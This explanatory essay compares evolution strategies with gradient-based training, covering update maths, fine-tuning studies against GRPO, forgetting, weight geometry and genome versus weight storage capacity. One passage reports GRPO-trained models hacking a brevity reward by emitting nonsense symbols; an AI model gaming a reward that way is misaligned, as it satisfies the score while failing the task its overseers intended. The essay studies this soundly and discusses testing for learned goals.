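$$\text{change} = \text{metric}\times\text{force} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

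The force is a slope of performance, and the metric determines how far that slope moves each parameter. The metric is the covariance matrix in natural selection and the learning rate in gradient descent. Adam computes its metric from past gradients and adds momentum, which Frank counts as bias.

Frank says that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so the fact that both processes fit it doesn't show that they are equally fast or build similar minds. The law is more useful for locating their differences. Engineers choose the metric, whereas a population inherits one. Strong selection also uses up the variation it needs, and mutation can take a long time to restore it. CMA-ES, a popular evolution strategy, avoids this by maintaining the variation among its copies.

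### How an evolution strategy updates a network

Ingo Rechenberg's original evolution strategy of 1965 compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. Later versions combined information from all the offspring. In *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), Tim Salimans and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games this way, with at most 1,440 copies of a network at a time. The method suits large clusters because machines can test copies independently and exchange only their scores.

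Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, use a version with four steps:

1. Draw a list of random numbers $\epsilon_i$ for each of $N$ copies, one number per parameter, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Multiply the numbers by a noise scale $\sigma$ and add them to the parent's parameters $\theta$ to make each copy.
3. Score every copy, then standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result $Z_i$.
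4. Update the parent, with $\alpha$ as the step size:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The algorithm moves the parent towards copies that did better than average and away from copies that did worse. It then discards those copies and makes a new set from the updated parent.

The two-parameter model $wx+b$ shows why this can recover the gradient. It starts with $w=1$ and $b=0$ and should predict 7 when $x$ is 2. Four hand-picked copies, with $\sigma=0.1$, give these scores:

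| Copy | Prediction | Squared error | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ raised by 0.1 | 2.2 | 23.04 | 1.26 |
| $w$ lowered by 0.1 | 1.8 | 27.04 | −1.27 |
| $b$ raised by 0.1 | 2.1 | 24.01 | 0.64 |
| $b$ lowered by 0.1 | 1.9 | 26.01 | −0.62 |

The weighted average raises $w$ by $0.63\alpha$ and $b$ by $0.32\alpha$, the same two-to-one ratio that the gradient gave, but without calculus. A real evolution strategy randomly changes all the parameters of each copy at once, so its estimate is much rougher.

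### The convergence theorem

An evolution strategy's update, averaged over infinitely many copies, climbs a smoothed landscape in which each point's height is the average score of the points around it. Smoothing can change the slope, so the average update may differ from the true gradient. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove when the average update approaches the true gradient in very large networks.

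How closely the average update matches the gradient depends on how far the copies are from the parent. By Pythagoras' theorem, changing each of $d$ parameters by about $\sigma$ moves a copy a total distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, this distance increases as networks grow. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average update converges to the gradient if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $d^{-1/2}$, which makes the total distance shrink towards zero. If $\sigma$ shrinks at exactly that rate, changes in the landscape's curvature can still distort the update. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on some smooth landscapes.

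The theorem assumes that the score varies smoothly within some fixed distance of the parent. Farther out, the score can jump suddenly but can't grow too fast. The theorem also assumes that the lengths of the parameter vector and the gradient don't increase with the size of the network.

The theorem concerns an average over all possible copies, so it doesn't establish how many copies a real run needs. A vanishingly small $\sigma$ can also be undesirable. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of puzzles changes only in jumps, when an answer flips between wrong and right, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an update that converged to that gradient would teach the model nothing. Dailey and colleagues used $\sigma=0.001$ on a model with 7 billion parameters, which puts each copy about 84 units from its parent, and smaller values worked worse.

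### Signal and noise

The disadvantage of lacking the gradient is easiest to see on a plain slope. Each random perturbation has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part along the gradient is a single random number of typical size 1. The sideways part covers the other $d-1$ dimensions, so its length is about $\sqrt{d-1}$.

On a plain slope, a copy's standardised score equals the part of its perturbation that lies along the gradient. A copy that went uphill gets a positive weight, and a copy that went downhill gets a negative weight, which reverses its direction. Both therefore push the parent uphill, and the average push has length $\alpha$ however many copies there are. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel:

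$$\text{signal}=\alpha,\qquad \text{noise}=\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the square root of parameters divided by copies is about 15,000, so the parent moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. Making the sideways noise as small as the uphill signal would take 7 billion copies.

Backpropagation on a batch of text takes about as much computation as running the model three times. Evolution strategies with 30 randomly altered copies of the model takes ten times as much on the same batch, and the resulting update direction is almost entirely noise. The gap is smaller when the only feedback is a pass-or-fail score, because reinforcement learning also has to estimate its gradient from random attempts.

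Repeated updates improve the ratio of uphill to sideways movement. If the uphill direction stayed the same for 500 updates, the uphill movement would add up to $500\alpha$, while the sideways movement, which keeps changing direction, would grow only by a factor of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. The total sideways movement would still be nearly 700 times the uphill movement.

Training can survive this because most sideways directions hardly affect the score. Dailey and colleagues' formula for the expected improvement has two terms. One is the gain from moving uphill, which doesn't depend on the number of copies. The other is a penalty for moving sideways on a curved landscape:

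$$\text{penalty}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}(Q)$$

$\operatorname{tr}(Q)$ adds up the downward curvature in every direction. Once there are enough copies to make the penalty small, more copies help little. In tests on Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per update levelled off at about 30 copies, although the noise was still thousands of times larger than the signal.

The model's parameters therefore wander. A separate study that Dailey and colleagues cite found that their total movement matched the prediction for a random walk to within a few percent. Plain gradient descent, by contrast, leaves a parameter unchanged if changing it would not affect the score. The wandering resembles genetic drift and could alter abilities that the training score doesn't measure.

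### Worse copies, better parent

Dailey and colleagues found that an evolution strategy can improve a model even when none of the copies it tries scores higher than their parent. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, on 800 small Sudoku puzzles, and separately on 800 Countdown problems, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each run lasted 500 updates, with 30 copies per update. At first, a substantial share of the copies outscored the parent. Partway through, that share fell to zero or nearly zero, but the parent kept improving.

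They saw the same pattern in another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and in an image classifier with 60,000 parameters that started from random weights. The effect was strongest when they tested every copy on the whole fixed set of problems, because smaller batches gave noisier scores and let some copies beat the parent by luck.

This is possible because the update rule doesn't use the parent's score. Suppose the parent solves 70% of the puzzles and three copies solve 50%, 52% and 54%. Standardising the copies' scores gives them weights of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The parent then moves towards the third copy and away from the first, although both solve far fewer puzzles than the parent.

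The copies are worse because they all move far across a curved landscape. In billions of dimensions, random perturbations have almost the same length, so the copies lose about the same amount to curvature if the landscape curves similarly in all directions. Standardising the scores removes that shared loss and leaves the differences between directions. The parent then moves only about 7.6 units, compared with about 84 for each copy. Because the loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, the parent loses only about 1/120 as much as a typical copy. The gain from moving uphill can exceed that smaller loss.

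Dailey and colleagues tested whether the ranking of distant copies carries information by scoring the model at several distances along each of 300 random directions. Directions that scored relatively well far from the parent also tended to score relatively well close to it, even where every distant copy was worse than the parent. The correlation weakened as the gap between the two distances grew, but it remained positive in most cases.

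Smaller perturbations produced copies that beat the parent, but training was slower. Close to the parent, accuracy jumps as individual answers flip, which hides the overall slope. Larger perturbations make the real differences between directions easier to detect, but if they are too large, the slope near the parent no longer predicts the scores. The best size is somewhere in between, and at that size all the copies can easily be worse than their parent.

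Averaging across the copies also helps. When the researchers moved the parent a short way towards only the best of its 30 copies, it improved, but less than under the full update. On a constant slope, a step in the best of 30 random directions would climb only about 37% as far as a step of the same length along the weighted average.

Dailey and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they call this a new optimisation paradigm, distinct from gradient descent. In their own model, the useful part of the update still points along the gradient. The surprise is how much sideways movement a large network can tolerate. The result does separate evolution strategies from natural selection, because the method builds the next network from a weighted average of thirty siblings, with the worst siblings' differences reversed, and no animal inherits its genome that way.

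### Training a language model from scratch

Those language models had already been pretrained with gradients. Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy for pretraining itself, which required far more copies. Normally, each copy needs a random number for every parameter, and moving them around wastes most of a graphics processor's capacity. Their method, EGGROLL, multiplies two much smaller sets of random numbers to make the perturbation for each table of parameters. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the simplest version needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. Each perturbation is restricted to a simple pattern, but adding up many of them can produce more complex ones. For billion-parameter models with large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster.

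Evolution strategies trained a small six-layer network to predict text one character at a time, using populations from 2 to 1,048,576 copies. Its best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better). A six-layer Transformer trained by backpropagation, with the same amount of data in each update, reached 3.58. The difference of 0.18 bits means the evolved network gave the correct next byte about 13% more probability on average. Neither is a good language model, since large modern ones get below 1 bit per byte.

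The run with the largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation run, but the two networks were different, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients.

| | Evolution strategy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Recurrent network | Transformer |
| Number format | 8-bit integers | 32-bit floating point |
| Test loss (bits per byte) | 3.40 | 3.58 |
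| Relative GPU-hours | About 180 | 1 |

The recurrent network had no explicit activation functions, which normally let a network compute more than straight-line relationships. Instead, it relied on the clipping of 8-bit numbers that exceed their range. Backpropagation has trouble with such rounding and clipping, and Sarkar and colleagues chose the design partly to show that an evolution strategy can train it. The Transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, which usually trains Transformers much better. A run with Adam, or one that used 180 times the computation to train a larger Transformer, might well have reversed the ranking.

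The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can pretrain a small language model, and that extra computation can improve the result from a fixed amount of data. It also shows that population size matters more here than in Dailey and colleagues' puzzles, since a population of 2 did far worse than larger ones on the same data. A network of this size probably has a few million parameters, so with a million copies the noise would be only about twice the signal. A network that starts from random weights may tolerate less sideways movement than one already trained by gradients, although 16 copies were enough for the small image classifier.

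An earlier comparison used the same network for both methods. Dailey and colleagues report that Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley (2017) found an evolution strategy could match backpropagation's progress per update, but with populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands of network copies. Each update required running every copy separately.

### What evolution strategies leave out

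These experiments compare two ways of adjusting a network's weights. They don't simulate biological evolution, and several of the differences affect what we can infer from them.

Sexual species recombine genes, so useful mutations that arose in different animals can end up in the same descendant. The evolution strategies described here have no mating, but their weighted average has a similar and more thorough effect because it combines information from every copy in a single step. These strategies discard the population after each step, whereas a species carries its variation into the next generation. Past selection in a species therefore affects which changes are easy to make next, as it did in the salt-adapted worms.

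Evolution strategies also skip development, since they change the finished network's weights directly, as gradient descent does. If an evolution strategy produced a network with the same goals as one trained by gradients, that would suggest the gradient itself makes little difference to goals. We still wouldn't know whether selecting genomes that build learning brains would produce those goals too.

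Finally, the conditions that determine an animal's fitness keep changing. Kopp and Matuszewski describe models in which the best value of a trait moves steadily, as it might when the climate warms. The population follows at a constant distance, but if the best value moves too fast, the population dies out even though it still has genetic variation. They conclude that sustainable rates of genetic change usually don't exceed a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. By contrast, the 800 puzzles never changed, and a network doesn't go extinct when all its copies score badly.

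## One language model fine-tuned by evolution strategies and by reinforcement learning

Two training methods can produce different models with the same score, because a score measures only part of what a model does. Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model, is a good place to look for such differences because researchers can give both methods the same starting weights, questions and scoring.

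The usual gradient-based method in these comparisons is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one question, choosing each token partly at random. The program scores the answers, standardises the scores within the group, and uses backpropagation to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. An evolution strategy also standardises its scores, but it randomly alters the weights instead of choosing tokens at random. Each altered copy always picks its most likely token, so the copies' answers differ only because their weights differ.

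### The Countdown results

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared the methods on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a model given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950 could answer $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. They trained seven open models, using 30 copies per update for the evolution strategy, and also tried PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Each method used the same number of scored answers in training. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution strategy run.

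| Model | Accuracy before (%) | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In most cases the evolution strategy needed less than 20% of the evaluations to match reinforcement learning.

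That is surprising, given how much computation an evolution strategy needed to pretrain even a tiny language model. But here the model can already do arithmetic and write English, and GRPO's gradient is also a noisy estimate because each answer gets only one score. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, only a few of which determined whether it was right, and GRPO gives them all the same credit.

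Reinforcement learning can get stuck when a model rarely succeeds, as with the smallest Qwen model. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a group of 30 answers has only a 3% chance of including a correct one. When every answer is wrong, GRPO has no information about which was closest to being right. Qiu and colleagues suggest that altering the weights can produce better models to explore from, whereas reinforcement learning can't make progress until the original model succeeds.

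### A stronger baseline

Much of the evolution strategy's lead probably came from weak reinforcement learning runs. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy code but a different implementation of GRPO.

| Countdown accuracy (%) | Evolution strategy, Qiu | Evolution strategy, Abdi | GRPO, Qiu | GRPO, Abdi |
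|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.3 | 53.0 | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the two groups' evolution strategy results nearly agree, but Abdi and colleagues' GRPO result is almost three times the other group's. Abdi and colleagues report peak scores during training, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. The 2026 conference version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* claims that the method can outperform "established RL implementations", which is narrower than the original claim about existing methods.

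The 20% figure doesn't seem to hold in general either. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to about 75% accuracy on Countdown with each method. By their accounting, the evolution strategy used 600,000 scored answers per task and GRPO about 40,000. Each GRPO answer took four times as much computation, because of backpropagation and an extra run of a reference model, so the evolution strategy used 3.7 times as much computation overall. They didn't look for the fewest answers each method needed. Still, the evolution strategy used 15 times as many answers as GRPO, whereas Qiu and colleagues' result would suggest a fifth as many.

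### Short answers and nonsense symbols

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model only for brevity. The score was minus the difference in length, in characters, between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. If the question asks for a primary colour, "Red" scores 0, but so do any other three characters. "Blue" is also correct but scores −1. A model can therefore score 0 whether or not it answers the question, so the experiment tests what each method does with an ambiguous objective.

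Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on two questions and tested it on eight others, with four runs at each setting. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Larger penalties prevented this. The evolution strategy had no penalty and never produced the nonsense, yet it scored just as well. It reached a mean reward of 0.92 while moving the output probabilities about half as far as GRPO with a penalty, which reached 0.91.

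The proposed explanation has two parts. An evolution strategy raises the average score of many randomly altered copies of the model, so a trick has to keep working when the weights change. Qiu and colleagues think a hacked solution usually wouldn't. GRPO makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a single symbol that earns a high score and then reinforce it.

This is plausible, but a more direct test would have been to randomly alter a hacked GRPO model and see whether the nonsense persisted. The argument also would not rule out simple tricks. The right answers to the two training questions were "8" and "No", so a model that replied "8" to everything would score 0 and −1. A habit that simple might easily survive small changes to the weights.

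The evidence is also thin. It comes from one model, one artificial task and eight runs at the two evolution strategy settings that scored well enough to report. None of the eight runs produced a hack, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hacking rate as high as 31%. The result suggests that the optimiser can affect which of two equally rewarded behaviours appears, but the experiment is too small to show that evolution strategies resist reward hacking in general.

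### Forgetting

A model can lose other abilities while its accuracy on the training task stays high. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy was near its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to roughly 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

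Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in succession: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. After each task they tested it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length. The model had not trained on either test.

| | Original model | After evolution strategy | After GRPO |
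|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 77.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| IFEval (%) | 79.7 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

With the evolution strategy, the model lost general knowledge but improved at following instructions. With GRPO the reverse happened, so either method could have looked better on a single held-out test. Performance on earlier tasks suffered more under the evolution strategy. When the sequence was repeated with a Llama model, in a single run, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as the model learned the later tasks with the evolution strategy, but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

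### Two distant models with no barrier between them

The two models' weights differ much more than their scores. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the evolution strategy's model ended up 87 to 107 times as far from the original weights as GRPO's, depending on the stage. The two changes were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about $10^{-4}$ (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

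Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the two models in different proportions, for example 75% of one and 25% of the other. Accuracy changed smoothly as the proportions changed, and some blends did better than either original model. Although the two models were very different, there was no loss barrier, or stretch of bad models, between them.

Their explanation is that almost all of this distance comes from the evolution strategy's random walk through directions that don't affect the score. With $N$ copies and step size $\alpha$, each update typically changes an irrelevant parameter by $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$. Successive changes are unrelated, so their squares add up. Over $T$ updates and $d$ parameters:

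$$\text{expected squared distance} = \frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}$$

Hoy and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and 100 updates on 4.02 billion parameters. The formula predicts a distance of 86.8, and they measured 87.3. After all four tasks, or 400 updates, it predicts 173.7, and they measured 173.0. The formula does not depend on the task or on what the model learned.

GRPO doesn't drift this way, so its model stays close to the original. A long random walk through billions of dimensions will also be almost at right angles to any particular short path. If most of the distance between the two models lies in directions that don't affect the task, blending them should do little harm. The same account may also explain why MMLU fell, since a direction that doesn't affect Countdown can still matter for chemistry or history. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model along the evolution strategy's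 direction, its other abilities declined much as they did along random directions.

The cosine is too small for the evolution strategy to have simply made the same change as GRPO and added noise. GRPO moved the model about 1 unit on Countdown. If the evolution strategy's 87 units had included that same movement, the cosine would have been about 0.01, a hundred times the measured value. So either the two methods found different useful changes, or most of GRPO's movement was also irrelevant to the task.

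In an independent comparison, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at the 100 parameters that each method changed most in each of two models. Under the evolution strategy, 72 of the 100 in one model and 80 in the other were in normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Under GRPO, all 100 in one model were in the table that turns tokens into numbers, and all 100 in the other were in the final layer, which chooses the next token. Hoy and colleagues had also found that normalisation layers depart most from a pure random walk, although not in the same way in both of their models.

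### Later comparisons

Ba and colleagues doubt that large movements in the weights necessarily cause forgetting. Their evolution strategy moved models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their performance on tasks outside the training set. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so overfitting might explain their result too. Ba and colleagues could also undo most of the smaller weight changes, over 90% of all changes in some models, and keep most of the improvement on the task.

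*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) responds to the criticism that evolution strategies cause forgetting. It comes from Cognizant's AI lab, the source of much of the work on evolution strategies for language models. The abstract in Cognizant's *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies* describes the forgetting as drift that often reverses during training and can also occur under reinforcement learning. The proposed remedy is to pull the weights slightly back towards their starting values at every update. This limits the weights' random walk, while changes that improve the score can still persist.

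The two methods differ more consistently when the model is allowed many attempts at a problem. Ba and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics, using the same amount of computation for each method, and averaged its results over six benchmarks.

| | Original model | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one try (%) | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| Correct at least once in 32 tries (%) | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |

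GRPO makes the model's most likely answers even more likely, which helps on the first try but can make rarer correct answers disappear. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, also from Cognizant, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On three mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning lost the ability to solve 106 problems that the original had solved, and gained the ability to solve 52 others. With an evolution strategy, it lost 24 and gained 84. In more than a quarter of the losses under reinforcement learning, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, whereas the evolved model's wrong answers varied more. The reinforcement learning model was another group's published version, so the optimiser may not be the only cause. But Ba and colleagues' matched runs also support this difference,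 and it is the best-supported difference in behaviour between the two methods.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing conduct in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. Then they gave it 200 new harmful requests, eight times each, and measured how often it actually helped.

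| Training | Unsafe responses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4 |
| GRPO | 15.2 |
| Evolution strategy | 13.8 |
| Evolution strategy with a pull towards the starting weights | 9.9 |

Only the last version clearly improved on the original. GRPO used 1,000 training prompts and the evolution strategies used 30, with one run each, and Latif and colleagues say that this comparison can't isolate the optimiser's effect. The two evolution strategies shared the same prompts and settings, so the pull towards the starting weights is a more likely cause of the improvement than evolution. Because refusal was part of the training score, even a perfectly matched comparison would show only how well each method teaches refusal. To test whether the optimiser changes unscored behaviour, researchers could train on arithmetic and then measure refusals.

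### Goals

None of these studies measured learned goals. Models with many different goals could produce the same accuracy, variety of answers and refusal rates. Even the nonsense symbols show only that training found an easy way to raise the score, not that a high score was the model's goal. Researchers have looked for reward-seeking in large models trained by gradients, but these comparisons include no such test on a matched pair of models.

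An experiment could train copies of one model by each method on tasks where two goals earn the same score, as with the red doors in the maze, and then test the copies on tasks where those goals lead to different behavior. It would need many runs, since goals might vary as much between runs of one method as between methods. It would also need models whose goals were still unsettled. Every model here had been pretrained by gradient descent before the comparison began, and most had learned to follow instructions. If a model's goals form mainly in those earlier stages, both versions would inherit them, and a few hundred updates on arithmetic might change them very little.

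## What a genome can store and what a model's weights memorise

Natural selection leaves its results in DNA, and gradient descent leaves them in a model's weights. The genome is the smaller store, but it still holds plenty of specifics, and no large language model has room for more than a small fraction of its training data. These facts weaken a common argument that evolution had so little room that it had to find general rules, whereas a large network has room for memorisation, which means storing specifics of the training data instead of rules that carry over to new cases.

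### Two stores, measured in bits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the whole sequence comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of it could change without affecting anyone. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites an estimate that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection. That part could hold at most 116 megabytes, and probably holds less, because several different sequences can often do the same job. The rest may also store information, since selection too weak to detect at any single position could still shape a trait that depends on thousands of positions.

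The human brain has around $10^{14}$ synapses. Naming one of the cortex's roughly ten billion neurons takes 33 bits, so a list giving only the target of each synapse would need about $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 500,000 times what the human genome can hold. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* could store a complete table of the possible connections between its neurons many times over, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The worm has 302 neurons, so the table would have about 90,000 entries.

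The capacity of a model's weights is harder to measure. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, but it can't necessarily memorise 14 gigabytes of text. Memorisation is also hard to distinguish from skill. A model that correctly gives $2^{100}$ as 1267650600228229401496703205376 may have seen the number before or worked it out.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, handle this by treating memorisation as compression. They compare the trained model with a reference model that captures the general patterns in such data. The trained model has memorised a text to the extent that it makes the text cheaper to encode than the reference model does:

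$$\text{memorised bits} = \log_2\frac{\max(p_{\text{model}},\,p_{\text{reference}})}{p_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the reference model gives a word a probability of 1/8 and the trained model gives it 1/2, the trained model has memorised 2 bits. If both give it 1/2, the trained model has memorised 0 bits, because the reference model predicts the word equally well.

To find how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues used data with no patterns to generalise from. They built strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. They trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these strings. Total memorisation rose with the size of the set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only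 from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for memorisation.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives

$$7\times10^{9}\times 3.6 = 2.5\times10^{10}\ \text{bits} \approx 3.15\ \text{gigabytes}$$

That is four times the raw size of the human genome and about 27 times the part under detectable selection. The estimate is extrapolated from networks at most 1/350 of the model's size.

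Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and measured lower figures, about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model would hold 1.75 gigabytes.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows in proportion to parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest network that could recall every one. The number of facts grew exponentially with the network's width, and so much faster than the number of parameters, excluding the table that gives each name its own list of numbers. That table grew along with the set of facts. If the number of names grows in proportion to the $N$ facts and the width grows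 as $\log N$, the table has about $N\log N$ parameters. The facts carry about $N\log N$ bits, so the whole network still stores a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

### How fast selection can write

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with another. Take the one-gene model again, with a favoured variant at frequency $p$ and a small advantage $s$. Each generation, a fraction of about $s(1-p)$ of the population fails to reproduce for lack of it, and its frequency rises by about $sp(1-p)$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives a cost of $1/p$ for each unit of increase, so the total is

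$$\int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p}=\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

The total does not depend on the advantage $s$, so a variant that starts at one in 10,000 requires deaths or failures to reproduce equal to 9.2 times the population, whether it spreads quickly or slowly. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Haldane took the typical total to be about 30 times the population. If a species can sustain losing a tenth of its members this way each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations.

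In 1961, Motoo Kimura expressed Haldane's cost of selection in bits. By chance alone, a variant with a frequency of one in 10,000 would take over the population one time in 10,000. Making its takeover certain therefore takes $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits. Haldane's cost is the same logarithm in a different base, so a population that loses a tenth of its members to selection each generation gains about 0.14 bits per generation.

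Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised this reasoning in a 2007 blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, selection halves the possibilities, which gives one bit per generation for the whole gene pool. He also argued that removing each harmful copying error eventually takes one death. With one error per 100 million bases, selection could maintain only about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. But his simulation didn't reproduce the result, and he added a warning not to cite the calculation. In another programmer's version, the maintainable amount appeared to grow with the inverse square of the error rate, which would leave room for the entire genome.

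The calculation left out much of the effect of sex. As *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* recounts, the physicist David MacKay showed that selection adds information to a genome faster with recombination. Take a genome with 10,000 positions, each equally likely to start right or wrong. A typical animal has 5,000 right, give or take 50, and the better half of the population averages about 5,040. If those animals mate and their genes reshuffle completely, their offspring also average 5,040 and vary again around that average, so the next round of selection adds another 40. In MacKay's analysis, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the genome's size. Without sex, the gain is about one position per generation, because the population soon consists of near copies of its best member and further gains depend on new mutations.

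After one generation, each of the 10,000 positions is right 50.4% of the time. That makes 40 more positions correct than chance would, but the information they hold totals only 0.46 bits, within the one-bit limit. Information grows with the square of the bias, so after ten generations, when each position is right 54% of the time, the total is about 46 bits, where the old limit would have allowed ten.

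Hledík and colleagues prove a general bound that covers cases like this, and its logic is short. Suppose the next generation has $N$ members, each with $k$ parents. Without selection, the chance of drawing a parent with genotype $g$ equals that genotype's share of the population, $x_g$. Selection changes the chance to $x_g w_g$, where $w_g$ is fitness relative to the average. The information in that change, for a single draw, is

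$$C=\sum_g x_g w_g\log_2 w_g$$

Selection affects the next generation only through these $kN$ draws, so the information it adds per generation can't exceed

$$\Delta D\le kN\,C$$

Here $D$ measures how far selection has moved the population's likely state away from what mutation and chance would have produced. If half the animals breed equally and the others don't breed at all, $C$ is 1 bit. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain at most 20,000 bits in a generation, compared with one bit under the older argument. The older limit holds in the extreme case where only carriers of one rare variant can breed. The variant takes over immediately, but every draw selects for the same variant, so the draws are redundant. There is much less redundancy when selection acts weakly on many variants.

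Hledík and colleagues illustrate the bound with an effective population of 10,000 and $C=0.03$, which gives 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, or about 25 million years. They doubt that it accumulated this much information, because some selection was strong and wasteful, and changing conditions would have reversed earlier gains.

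A language model gets feedback far faster than evolution does. A well-trained model needs a little under 1 bit to encode each byte of text, or about 3 bits per token. A long paragraph of 200 tokens therefore supplies about 600 bits of feedback, which is the most that 10,000 lives could add to the gene pool in that example.

The model can't store all of this, however. At 3 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens come to $4.5\times10^{13}$ bits, about 1,800 times the 7-billion-parameter model's estimated capacity. Space limits what the model can store, but it is less clear what limits the genome. Hledík and colleagues calculate that typical populations could, under favourable conditions, maintain far more information than their genomes have room for, but nobody has measured how much any real genome contains.

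### A bottleneck between generations

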